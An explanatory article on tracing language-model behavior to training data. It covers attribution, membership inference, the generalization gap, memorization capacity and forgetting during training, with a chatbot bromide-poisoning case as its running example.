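# How training duration and the generalization gap affect tracing model behavior to training data

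## What it means to trace a model's behavior to its training data

A developer trains a language model on a very large number of documents by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts those documents well. Tracing a behavior to training data means starting from something the model wrote and looking for the documents that led to it. The central task is training data attribution, which estimates how a model's behavior would change if someone removed certain training examples or weighted them differently. Two related questions are whether a text was in the training data at all and whether the model memorized it. How well anyone can do this work depends a good deal on how long the model trained and how much better it predicts text it has seen than text it hasn't.

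*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in a medical journal, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbor was poisoning him. For three months he had eaten sodium bromide instead of table salt. He had read in a ChatGPT conversation that bromide can replace chloride, which is probably true for cleaning but not for food. His doctors never obtained the conversation and could only guess which version of the model he had used. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer also included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. Complaints about medical advice from chatbots have also reached the courts. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT discouraged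 a man from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism.

The doctors had no way to trace the bromide advice to the model's training data. Suppose an investigator at the developer has the conversation, the model and all the training data, and wants to know which documents led the model to give that advice.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The investigator might claim that a document was in the training data, that the model memorized it, or that it caused the advice. Four invented documents show how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

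| Document | In the data? | Does the model recite it? | Does the advice change without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post about aquarium salts | Yes | No | No |
| A pool-chemical safety notice that hundreds of sites carry | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chemistry worksheet on swapping chloride for bromide | Yes | No | Yes |
| A web page that reprinted the notice after training ended | No | Yes | No |

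The worksheet causes the model's bad advice, though no prompt gets the model to reproduce it. A search for suspicious text would find the safety notice first, because the model reproduces it on demand, but a model trained without the notice would give the same bad advice.

Strictly, a model can't memorize a document that it never saw in any form, and it learned the words of the reprinted page from the notice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore count near-duplicates as members of the training data, once the investigator has set how close a match must be. That choice affects how much text a model appears to complete without having seen it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages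 whose second half the models could complete word for word from the first. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again, and the new models still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments explained many of these completions, and others were predictable text, such as counting sequences. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

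When the training data is open, a search can settle whether a text was in it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to find word-for-word matches between a response from the open OLMo models and their full training data, which contains trillions of tokens. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from there or that they affected the response.

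Cooper and colleagues define a training passage as memorized when the model gives it unusually high probability, so showing memorization requires a comparison with similar passages the model wasn't trained on. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether its next ten tokens matched the originals. The model reproduced 7.54% of the continuations from its training data and 1.84% of those from comparable articles outside it, so roughly 24% of the apparent memorization was due to predictable text. Getting a model to reproduce a memorized passage is called extraction. A failed extraction is weak evidence that a passage wasn't in the training data, because models don't memorize everything they train on and can't be made to reproduce everything they have memorized.

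The causal claim is the hardest to establish, partly because a document's resemblance to a model's output is a poor guide to its influence. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library, that similarity in wording or meaning is typically not enough to predict influence. Training on one text can even cause a model to memorize another. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines 177 cases in which a model memorized an email address after further training on other text that overlapped with it. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, the model memorized only 10 of the addresses.

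### Loss, training steps and stages

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so lower is better. For a document of T tokens the loss is the average:

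L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The log-likelihood per token is the same number with the sign flipped.

Training lowers this loss in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of documents, computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the batch's loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters the opposite way. In its simplest form:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

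The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. Some attribution methods follow a document's effect through the run and need intermediate checkpoints, which developers often don't release.

A modern model is usually trained in several stages. Pretraining covers most of the text and produces general ability. Mid-training continues on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. Fine-tuning uses narrower material, such as example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the updates make answers like those more likely.

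Because of that last stage, the cause of a behavior may not be a document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation into why its models increasingly mentioned goblins in metaphors. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for that personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. A search of later fine-tuning data did find many goblin examples, but according to OpenAI, the models' own rewarded answers can end up in such data and reinforce the habit. An investigator who searched only for documents would have found those examples and missed the reward signal.

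### The leave-one-out effect

The ideal test of the causal claim is simple to describe: train the model again without the document and see what changes. The result is the leave-one-out effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, write it as a difference in loss on some test text:

effect = loss of the model retrained without the example − loss of the original model

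Suppose the original model has a loss of 1.20 nats per token on the sentence recommending bromide, and a model retrained without the worksheet has a loss of 1.25. The effect is 0.05 nats per token, and the positive sign means that training on the worksheet made the sentence more likely. Over 20 tokens, the effect adds up to one nat, which makes the sentence about 2.7 times as likely. The same formula measures memorization when the test text is the training example itself.

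Running this test on every document is rarely practical, because n training examples require n + 1 full training runs and a pretraining corpus can hold billions of documents. Two runs on identical data also differ, because they start from different random parameters and read the data in a different order, and this variation can easily hide a single document's effect. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the uncertainty, but halving it takes four times as many runs. A design that needs fewer runs, which Hammoudeh and Lowd credit to Feldman and Zhang, trains a collection of models on random subsets of the data and compares the average loss of those that saw the example with the average of those that didn't. Each run then gives information about every example, but the collection still takes far too much compute for the largest models. This is why researchers are interested in influence functions,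 formulas that approximate the effect from gradients and curvature without retraining.

Checking an attribution after the fact is often practical, at least for fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a biosecurity dataset, and used an attribution method to find the tokens that contributed most to its biosecurity knowledge. They dropped the top 10% and fine-tuned again. Loss on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they dropped a random 10%. This is good evidence that the chosen tokens mattered as a group, but it doesn't show which individual tokens mattered.

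The leave-one-out effect itself can miss the cause of a behavior when many documents teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that dozens of differently worded articles may state the same fact. If thirty worksheets teach the bromide swap, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so an investigator could correctly conclude that no single document was responsible, yet removing all thirty might end the advice. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of related examples is generally larger than the sum of their separate effects.

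Saying that training data "caused" a behavior also requires several choices. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists three: which behavior to measure, what to change in the data, and how to produce a new model from the changed data. In the bromide case, the behavior could be the loss on one sentence or the share of answers that a toxicologist would call dangerous. The change could be deleting the worksheet or giving it less weight, and the new model could come from a full retraining or a short update to the existing one. Li and colleagues tested such choices on a small image classifier, simple enough to compute the influences accurately. Changing a choice often changed how the training examples ranked by influence, and some pairs of rankings were nearly unrelated. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree and both be correct if they make different choices.

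### The generalization gap, and four ways to train longer

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's average performance on its training examples and its average performance on new examples from the same distribution. If the loss is 2.30 nats per token on training documents and 2.35 on new ones, the gap is 0.05. Both sets must come from the same distribution because other differences between them can also affect the loss. If the training data contains old news stories and the new examples are more recent ones, part of the difference will come from changes in the news.

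"Training longer" can mean four things, which may affect a document's traces differently. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps makes one pass through its corpus and reaches the worksheet at step 40,000.

If the developer made a second pass over the same corpus, the run would be 200,000 steps long and the model would train on the worksheet twice.

The developer could instead add 100,000 steps' worth of new documents. The model would still read the worksheet once, but among twice as many documents.

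The number of training steps after the worksheet also matters, even when the total is fixed. If the worksheet moves from step 40,000 to step 10,000 of the original run, 90,000 later updates can overwrite its effect on the model, instead of 60,000. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to forget examples from early in training unless those examples appear again.

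Finally, developers usually lower the learning rate during a run. A longer run spreads that decline over more steps, which changes how much each document affects the parameters. If the rate falls linearly to zero, then at step 40,000 it is at 60% of its starting value in a 100,000-step run and 80% in a 200,000-step run. The worksheet appears at the same step in both runs but produces a larger update in the longer one. The halfway checkpoint of the long run also isn't equivalent to the finished short run, because its learning rate is still at half its starting value.

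A short run and a long one usually differ in several of these at once. For instance, adding new documents at the end also raises the number of training steps after the worksheet from 60,000 to 160,000.

### Scoring a membership test

Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. Most methods score each document and classify it as a member if the score is high enough. Two numbers measure how well this works, and an example with ten documents is enough to show how they differ.

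Suppose we score each document by how much lower the model's loss on it is than the loss of a reference model, which is comparable but never saw the document. The comparison corrects for text that is easy to predict even without training on it. Five documents from the training data score 0.90, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and five documents that were not in it score 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00.

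The AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. There are 25 possible pairs, and the member scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUC is 0.60. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of members that the test catches when its threshold wrongly flags at most 1% of non-members. With five non-members, a single mistake would be a false-positive rate of 20%, so the threshold must be high enough to flag none of them, which here is 0.40. One of the five members scores above that, so the true-positive rate is 20%.

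If the top non-member scored 0.95 instead of 0.40, the AUC would fall only from 0.60 to 0.56, but the true-positive rate would drop to zero. The AUC summarizes the whole ranking, while someone claiming that a particular document was in the training data needs to know whether non-members also rank near the top. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds that the losses on training and test text overlap far more than they do for random data, so low scores on both measures are unsurprising for ordinary text.

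Ten documents are too few for a real test. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a threshold set from N non-members can guarantee a false-positive rate no lower than 1/(N + 1). With five non-members, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is one in six, and guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires at least 99 non-members.

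## What the generalization gap says about the traces of individual examples

The generalization gap describes a training set as a whole, while an investigator usually cares about one document in it. The gap limits how much a model can retain about single documents on average, but a few documents can be far from that average.

### A membership test built from the gap

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes membership inference as a game. Someone trains a model on examples drawn from a distribution, then flips a fair coin. On heads the attacker receives a random training example, and on tails a fresh example from the same distribution. The attacker can query the model and must decide which kind it received. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so random guessing has an advantage of 0, and an attacker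 with advantage a is right (1 + a)/2 of the time.

Suppose the model's loss on an example can never exceed some bound B. A very simple attack is to look up the loss and answer "not a member" with probability loss/B. On average, a new example gets that answer with probability (average loss on new examples)/B, and a training example gets it with probability (average loss on training examples)/B. The attack's advantage is the difference:

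advantage = (average loss on new examples − average loss on training examples) / B = gap / B

For a classifier, we can count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0. Then B is 1, the attack is to answer "member" whenever the model is right, and the advantage equals the gap in accuracy. Language models train on a loss with no upper bound, because the loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives the correct token approaches zero. To apply the theorem to a language model, we have to cap the loss or use a bounded measure, such as the share of tokens the model predicts wrongly.

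Yeom and colleagues also found this relationship in practice. They attacked image classifiers by comparing the loss on each image with the average training loss, using equal numbers of members and non-members. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models learn almost perfectly, 50.5% of the images the attack flagged were members, barely better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, the gap is much larger, and 87.4% of the flagged images were members.

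A large gap guarantees that a model leaks which examples it was trained on, but a model with a small gap can leak this too. To prove this, Yeom and colleagues built a training procedure that uses secret keys to generate three extra labeled images for every training image, and trains on those too. Anyone with the keys can generate the extra images for a candidate and check whether the model gives the expected labels. On MNIST, this attack had an advantage of at least 0.9 once the network was large enough, even though the gap was below 0.02 and accuracy fell by only 0.014. Real developers don't train this way, but the example shows that a small gap doesn't limit what a model retains about individual examples. That requires a different guarantee, such as differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one example can affect the trained model.

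### Why the average memorization score equals the gap

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines a memorization score for each training example of a classifier:

score of example i = P(right on i, after training on all the examples) − P(right on i, after training on all the examples except i)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. The score is the leave-one-out effect of an example on itself, measured in accuracy instead of loss. An example scores 1 if the model gets it right only after training on it, and 0 if training on it makes no difference.

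The average of the scores over all n examples, and then over all the training sets that the distribution could have produced, is the expected generalization gap. The first term averages to the expected accuracy on training examples. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, averages to the expected accuracy on new examples, because the model in that term never saw example i, which comes from the same distribution as the training data.

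There is one small discrepancy. The models in the second term trained on n − 1 examples instead of n, which according to Feldman typically changes the result by less than 1/n. (Feldman's printed lemma also has the two error rates in the wrong order, which would make the average score negative.)

### What a four-point gap can hide

A classifier with 99% accuracy on its 10,000 training examples and 95% accuracy on new ones has a generalization gap of 0.04, so we expect an average memorization score of 0.04. The simple attack flags 99% of members and 95% of non-members, so on an even mix of the two it is right (99% + 5%)/2 = 52% of the time.

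Very different sets of scores are consistent with these numbers. Every example might score 0.04, because the model gets it right in 99% of training runs that include it and 95% of those that don't. Or the scores might be concentrated in a few examples:

| Number of examples | Right after training on it? | Right without training on it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 400 | Yes | No | 1 |
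| 100 | No | No | 0 |

Here the model has fully memorized 4% of its training set and nothing else. The gap is still 0.04, and the simple attack is right 52% of the time, as before. But if an attacker knew which 400 examples were in the middle row, a correct answer from the model on one of them would prove that it was in the training data. Stronger attacks use reference models to identify such examples.

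If no score is negative, the gap does limit how many examples can have high scores. The share that scores t or more can be at most gap/t, so with a gap of 0.04, at most 8% of examples can score 0.5 or higher. In a large training set, that limit still allows many high-scoring examples. With a gap of 0.001, a million out of a billion documents could be fully memorized. The investigator in the bromide case can therefore infer from a small gap that the average document left little trace, but can't tell whether the chemistry worksheet did.

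### Why rare examples leave larger traces

Feldman also gives a reason to expect concentrated scores. Real data contains many small subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species from an unusual angle, and many of them appear only once in a training set of n examples. Memorizing a subpopulation's only example helps with future cases if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the distribution, but is almost useless if it is much rarer. A learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorize both kinds to be as accurate as possible.

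Failing to fit such an example raises the learner's expected error by the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates this for 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each one-off example that the learner doesn't fit adds at least about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of training examples. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and a learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error, which is about 15% with ten classes. The calculation assumes that the learner can't work out the right answer for a rare subpopulation from the rest of the data, and there is less need to memorize when it can.

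In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this argument by training thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, about 32% of training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The high-scoring images were a mix of atypical photos, outliers and mislabeled ones, as the theory predicts.

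They then looked for individual training images with a large effect on a particular test image. A training image counted if it had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the probability of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. On ImageNet, 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set) had at least one such training image, and 1,298 of them had exactly one. On CIFAR-100, removing all the influential training images lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that drop came from the affected images. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown how much those test images depended on a few training images.

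These experiments are evidence that rare examples matter, but weaker evidence that they matter when the generalization gap is small. Image classifiers of this kind typically fit 95% to 100% of their training data, and the CIFAR-100 models trained on 70% of the data were only about 72% accurate on test images, so the gap was large and their average score had to be high. On MNIST, where the gap is smaller, Feldman and Zhang found far fewer test images that depended on individual training images, only 33, but 31 of those depended on just one.

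Memorized rare examples may also be useful beyond their own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument and suggests that memorization can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Counterfactual memorization in language models

A language model predicts many tokens per document and may get only some of them right. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, 2021) therefore adapt Feldman's score by using the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. A document's counterfactual memorization is the average of that share over models trained on the document, minus the average over models that weren't.

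"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" took about 2.1 million documents from each of three text collections. For each collection, it trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. On RealNews, a collection of news articles, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in training articles and 31.1% in new ones. By Feldman's result, the average memorization score should equal this gap, about 0.165. Of the articles, 85% scored 0.2 or less, but an announcement written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65. Foreign-language text, tables and lists also tended to score high, followed by reports of specific events. An automatically generated article about stock options scored 0.04.

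The score misses memorization of text that has many near-duplicates. Models that didn't train on one copy probably trained on another, so they predict the text well too. The widely copied pool-chemical notice would therefore score close to zero and add almost nothing to the generalization gap, even though the model can recite it. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

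A document with a high score can still have little effect on the model's predictions for other documents. Zhang and colleagues used the same models to measure how much each training document improved those predictions. Documents with low scores had little effect on any other document, but the largest effects also became much smaller above a score of about 0.4. They suggest that many of the most memorized documents are low-quality text with nothing useful for predicting other documents. The largest effects were between almost identical documents, such as two copies of the same Reuters article.

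More epochs increased the scores. About 59% of RealNews articles had scores that rose throughout training, and no score fell significantly except from noise or early instability. However, part of the increase may have occurred because models trained without an article got worse at predicting it, which can raise its score even if models trained with it get no better. Accuracy on new text started to fall after about five of the 60 epochs.

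Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure that avoids this problem in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. The measure, contextual memorization, compares the model's loss on a text with the lowest loss that a model trained without the text reaches on it at any epoch. Suppose a model trained on the worksheet ends with a loss of 2.0 nats per token on it. For a model trained without the worksheet, the loss falls to 2.3 at epoch 5 and then rises to 2.8 by epoch 60. A counterfactual comparison at epoch 60 gives a difference of 0.8 nats per token, while the stricter comparison gives 0.3.

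Even by this stricter measure, Ghosh and colleagues found that models had already memorized some strings by the time they predicted new text best. They mainly used artificial languages with known grammars, so they could distinguish learning the grammar from memorizing strings. Stopping training when performance on new text peaks therefore reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it.

### How much a model can store

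Memorization can also be measured in bits. A model that gives a text higher probability can compress it into fewer bits, and the number of bits is the total loss in nats divided by 0.693. *How much do language models memorize?* defines unintended memorization as the information a model holds about its particular dataset, beyond what it has learned about text in general. In practice, this is the number of bits the model saves on a text compared with a reference model that captures the general patterns. If the reference model's loss on a 500-token worksheet is 2.50 nats per token and the trained model's is 2.46, the trained model saves 20 nats, or about 29 bits.

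To measure total capacity, the paper trained models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so every bit saved must come from memorization. The total number of bits saved grew with the dataset, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that is 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes.

Like the gap, capacity limits the average trace. If that model trained on a trillion tokens and used all its capacity for memorization, it could store only about five bits per 1,000-token document on average. But a 50-token passage with a loss of 2.5 nats per token under the reference model takes about 180 bits to store completely, so the same model could store up to 30 million such passages if it stored nothing about the rest of its training data.

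The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on how the models are trained and what kind of data they store. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement by fine-tuning all the weights of a small model on random tokens. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, so a short run can considerably underestimate capacity. When they trained only LoRA adapters, which are small added weight matrices, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random tokens and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

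Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, arguing that earlier studies trained models too briefly and tuned their settings too little to show how capacity grows with model size. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that could learn them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which would make a fixed number of bits per parameter misleading. However, the table that stores a vector for each entity also grew with the number of facts, and it isn't clear how far the result extends to large models trained on ordinary text. It is safer to treat 3.6 bits per parameter as a measurement for one type of model and training than as a constant.

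### What happens when the data exceeds capacity

*How much do language models memorize?* finds that unintended memorization of ordinary text increases with dataset size until the model is full, and then decreases. As the dataset grows, the loss on new text falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The second fall begins when the data contains more information than the model can store, probably because the model can no longer store examples separately and has to rely on patterns they share.

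This is one reason to distinguish between training longer on new documents and training longer by repeating old ones. New documents add information that the model has to fit into the same capacity, which favors shared patterns. Repeating old documents gives the model another chance to store their contents without adding new information.

The paper also fits a formula for how well an attacker can detect members from the model's loss. It measures success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are members with the share of members flagged. Flipping a coin on an even mix gives 0.5. The formula is:

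F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (x − 33.14)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The paper prints x as capacity divided by data size, but this must be upside down. That ratio goes to zero as the data grows without limit, and the formula then gives an F1 of about 1.0, or almost perfect detection. The paper correctly states that the limit should be 0.5, which the formula gives only if x is data size divided by capacity.

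To test the formula, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on datasets of three sizes, chosen to give predicted F1 scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The observed scores were 0.546, 0.711 and 0.959. The predictions were good, although the middle one was about four points too high.

The formula covers attacks that use only the model's loss, and it predicts their success on average examples. A prediction near 0.5 therefore doesn't mean an attacker with reference models would fail, or that every document is equally hard to detect. In the paper's data, the model memorized texts with many rare words the most.

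## When memorization forms during training and when it fades

The measures discussed so far mostly describe a finished model. A document that the model could recite partway through training may leave no recognizable trace by the end, and the investigator in the bromide case would see only what remained.

### The 32-token test

Most research on when memorization forms and fades during training measures extraction. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) defines a string as k-extractable if it appears in the training data and the model generates it from the k tokens that come before it. With k set to 32, the test gives the model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and lets it generate the next 32 greedily, always choosing the most probable token. The passage counts as memorized only if all 32 generated tokens match the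 original.

A passage fails the test if even one token is wrong, so gradual learning can look sudden. If errors are independent, about 3% of passages will pass when the model gets 90% of tokens right, and about 52% will pass when it gets 98% right. Real errors aren't independent, though. Biderman and colleagues found far more perfect scores than a constant error rate would produce.

The choice of measure can reverse the order in which a model seems to memorize things. Ghosh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an artificial language and followed three strings that appeared in the data at different frequencies. They first used a fixed loss threshold, which, like extraction, measures only how well the model reproduces a string. The most common string crossed the threshold at epoch 6, the next at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The order reversed when they instead compared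 the loss on each string with that of a model that had never seen it. Training on the rest of the data had already given the model much of what it needed to predict the common string, so it began memorizing that string later.

### Early studies of memorizing and forgetting

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and measured how often each model's top choice for the next token was correct on its training data. This test is much looser than the 32-token test because it scores each token separately and always gives the model the correct preceding text. On 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, larger models needed fewer epochs to reach 90% accuracy. They also got more of their training data right before their performance on new text started to worsen, so overfitting alone can't explain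 why they memorized faster.

Tirumala and colleagues studied forgetting by pausing training, training the models once on a batch of held-out text, and then resuming training on the normal data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly and then leveled off, at a higher value for larger models, and the researchers concluded that larger models forget less. However, a model that never saw the batch would also predict many of its tokens correctly, and a larger model would predict more of them. The accuracy measure doesn't subtract this baseline, so some of the difference between model sizes may come from better prediction rather than better retention.

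Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, avoid this problem by measuring forgetting through attacks that correct for how easy each example is. They consider an example forgotten if, k steps after the model last trained on it, a given attack succeeds no more often than some chosen rate. For speech and language models, they inserted made-up phrases called canaries and measured how hard each one was to guess:

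exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true canary when sorted by loss)

If there are 1,024 possible canaries and the true one has the lowest loss, its exposure is 10. If it ranks 512th, its exposure is 1.

Jagielski and colleagues trained a speech recognition model on data that included 20 copies of each canary, then removed all the canaries after 50,000 steps. Average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the next 10,000 steps, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, only slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen. In a language model with 110 million parameters, canaries with up to 100 copies returned to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps.

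Repetition slowed forgetting considerably. In an image classifier, images inserted ten times were easier to detect 20,000 steps later than images inserted once were 200 steps later. Images that were hard to classify also left longer-lasting traces. Images inserted just before a tenfold drop in the learning rate were forgotten more slowly than images inserted just after it, because the model learned the earlier images through much larger updates than the ones that followed. Unlike in Tirumala and colleagues' experiments, model size had little effect, possibly because even the smallest model was large enough to memorize well.

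Forgetting in this sense depends on what the attacker knows. In an experiment on small images, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker all the training data and the exact batch order. The attacker could then repeat the training run with and without an example and check which result matched the real model. This worked 97% of the time, even for examples last used about 90 epochs earlier. Ordinary attacks could no longer detect these examples, but the examples still affected the exact parameter values. A developer with complete records could try the same method, but it would take as much compute as training the model again, and large runs are rarely exactly reproducible.

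Biderman and colleagues wanted to predict which passages a finished model would recite. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that all trained on the same data in the same order. To compare checkpoints fairly, they tested only passages from the first 16% of the data, which every checkpoint had already seen. For the 12-billion-parameter model, they found:

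| Training completed | Extractable passages that stay extractable to the end | Share of the finished model's extractable passages already extractable |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 92% | 50% |
| 45% | 91% | 64% |
| 72% | 92% | 81% |
| 86% | 94% | 92% |

By the end of training, the model could no longer recite about 8% of the passages it could recite at the first checkpoint. At that checkpoint, it couldn't yet recite half of the passages that the finished model could, even though it had already trained on them. A passage that the model can recite at an early checkpoint will therefore probably be one the finished model can recite, but the model may still learn to recite others it has already seen. Small models have the same limitation when used to predict what a larger model can recite. The 12-billion-parameter model could recite 96% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model could, but the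 smaller model could recite only 20% of those that the larger one could.

In later experiments, signs of memorization appeared much earlier in training than the 32-token test suggests. A passage's position in the training data also affected whether the model memorized it when researchers controlled the position of every copy. Biderman and colleagues had relied on an earlier finding that position had no effect in Pythia.

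### Splitting one training step into its effects

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, went back to Pythia to find out what strengthens and weakens a passage's trace at each step. They start with the change in the model's loss on the passage from one step to the next, and split it by cause:

change in loss = sum of the effects of the examples in the batch + effect of momentum + effect of weight decay

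Momentum is the part of the update that the optimizer (the software that adjusts the parameters) carries over from earlier steps. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Each effect is then a product:

effect = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage reacts to movement of the parameters, measured as the length of the passage's average gradient along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. Update size is how far this part of the update moves the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the passage's gradient and this part of the update. It runs from −1 to 1, with the sign set so that positive alignment lowers the loss on the passage and negative alignment raises it. An update with zero alignment can change the model substantially without affecting the passage. Because the gradient is averaged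 over the whole path, the effects add up exactly to the change in loss.

Suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 5. Its own copy in the batch contributes an update of size 0.01 with an alignment of 0.3, which changes the loss by −(5 × 0.01 × 0.3) = −0.015 nats. The rest of the batch contributes an update of size 0.10 with an alignment of −0.03, which changes the loss by +0.015 nats and cancels the improvement. A slight conflict with the other data can undo what the model learned from the passage because the other data moves the parameters much further. The other data also moves them at every step, while copies of the passage may be thousands of steps apart.

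### Why repeated passages get overwritten and some rare ones survive

Eichin and colleagues compared four groups of 32 passages. The finished model can reproduce both "recited" passages, which have more than five copies in the training data, and "recollected" passages, which have at most five. The other two groups are controls, which have similar numbers of copies but which the finished model can't reproduce. The researchers left out code and passages with repeating patterns, which a model can often complete without having memorized them.

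In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average loss on recited passages separated from the loss on controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, almost double the share in the controls. Full extraction came later, with almost half of the memorized passages passing the 32-token test about halfway through training. Much of the memorization thus formed while the model was still learning basic grammar, since its grammar test scores first leveled off around step 10,000.

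Recited, recollected and control passages had broadly similar trends in sensitivity and update size, but they differed more clearly in self-alignment, the alignment between a passage's gradient and the update from training on a copy of that passage. After the first few hundred steps, self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. Training on a memorized passage therefore did more to lower the loss on that passage than training on a control did to lower the control's loss.

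The rest of the training data affected each kind of memorized passage differently. For recited passages, alignment with the other data was positive until step 128, turned negative by step 256 and kept falling until the end. Weight decay also worked against them. Other training thus kept overwriting these passages, and the model needed more copies to restore them. For recollected passages, alignment stayed close to zero, so the model could keep them without seeing them again. Most of the overwriting happened in the model's lower layers, where the loss on memorized passages was also most sensitive to changes.

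Rare passages in general may still be overwritten. Eichin and colleagues chose the groups by what the finished model could recite, so any rare passage that the model memorized and then lost would be in the control group. The controls' alignment with other data was near zero on average, so a passage needs more than a lack of overwriting to survive. The model must also learn it strongly from very few copies, which fits the higher self-alignment of recollected passages.

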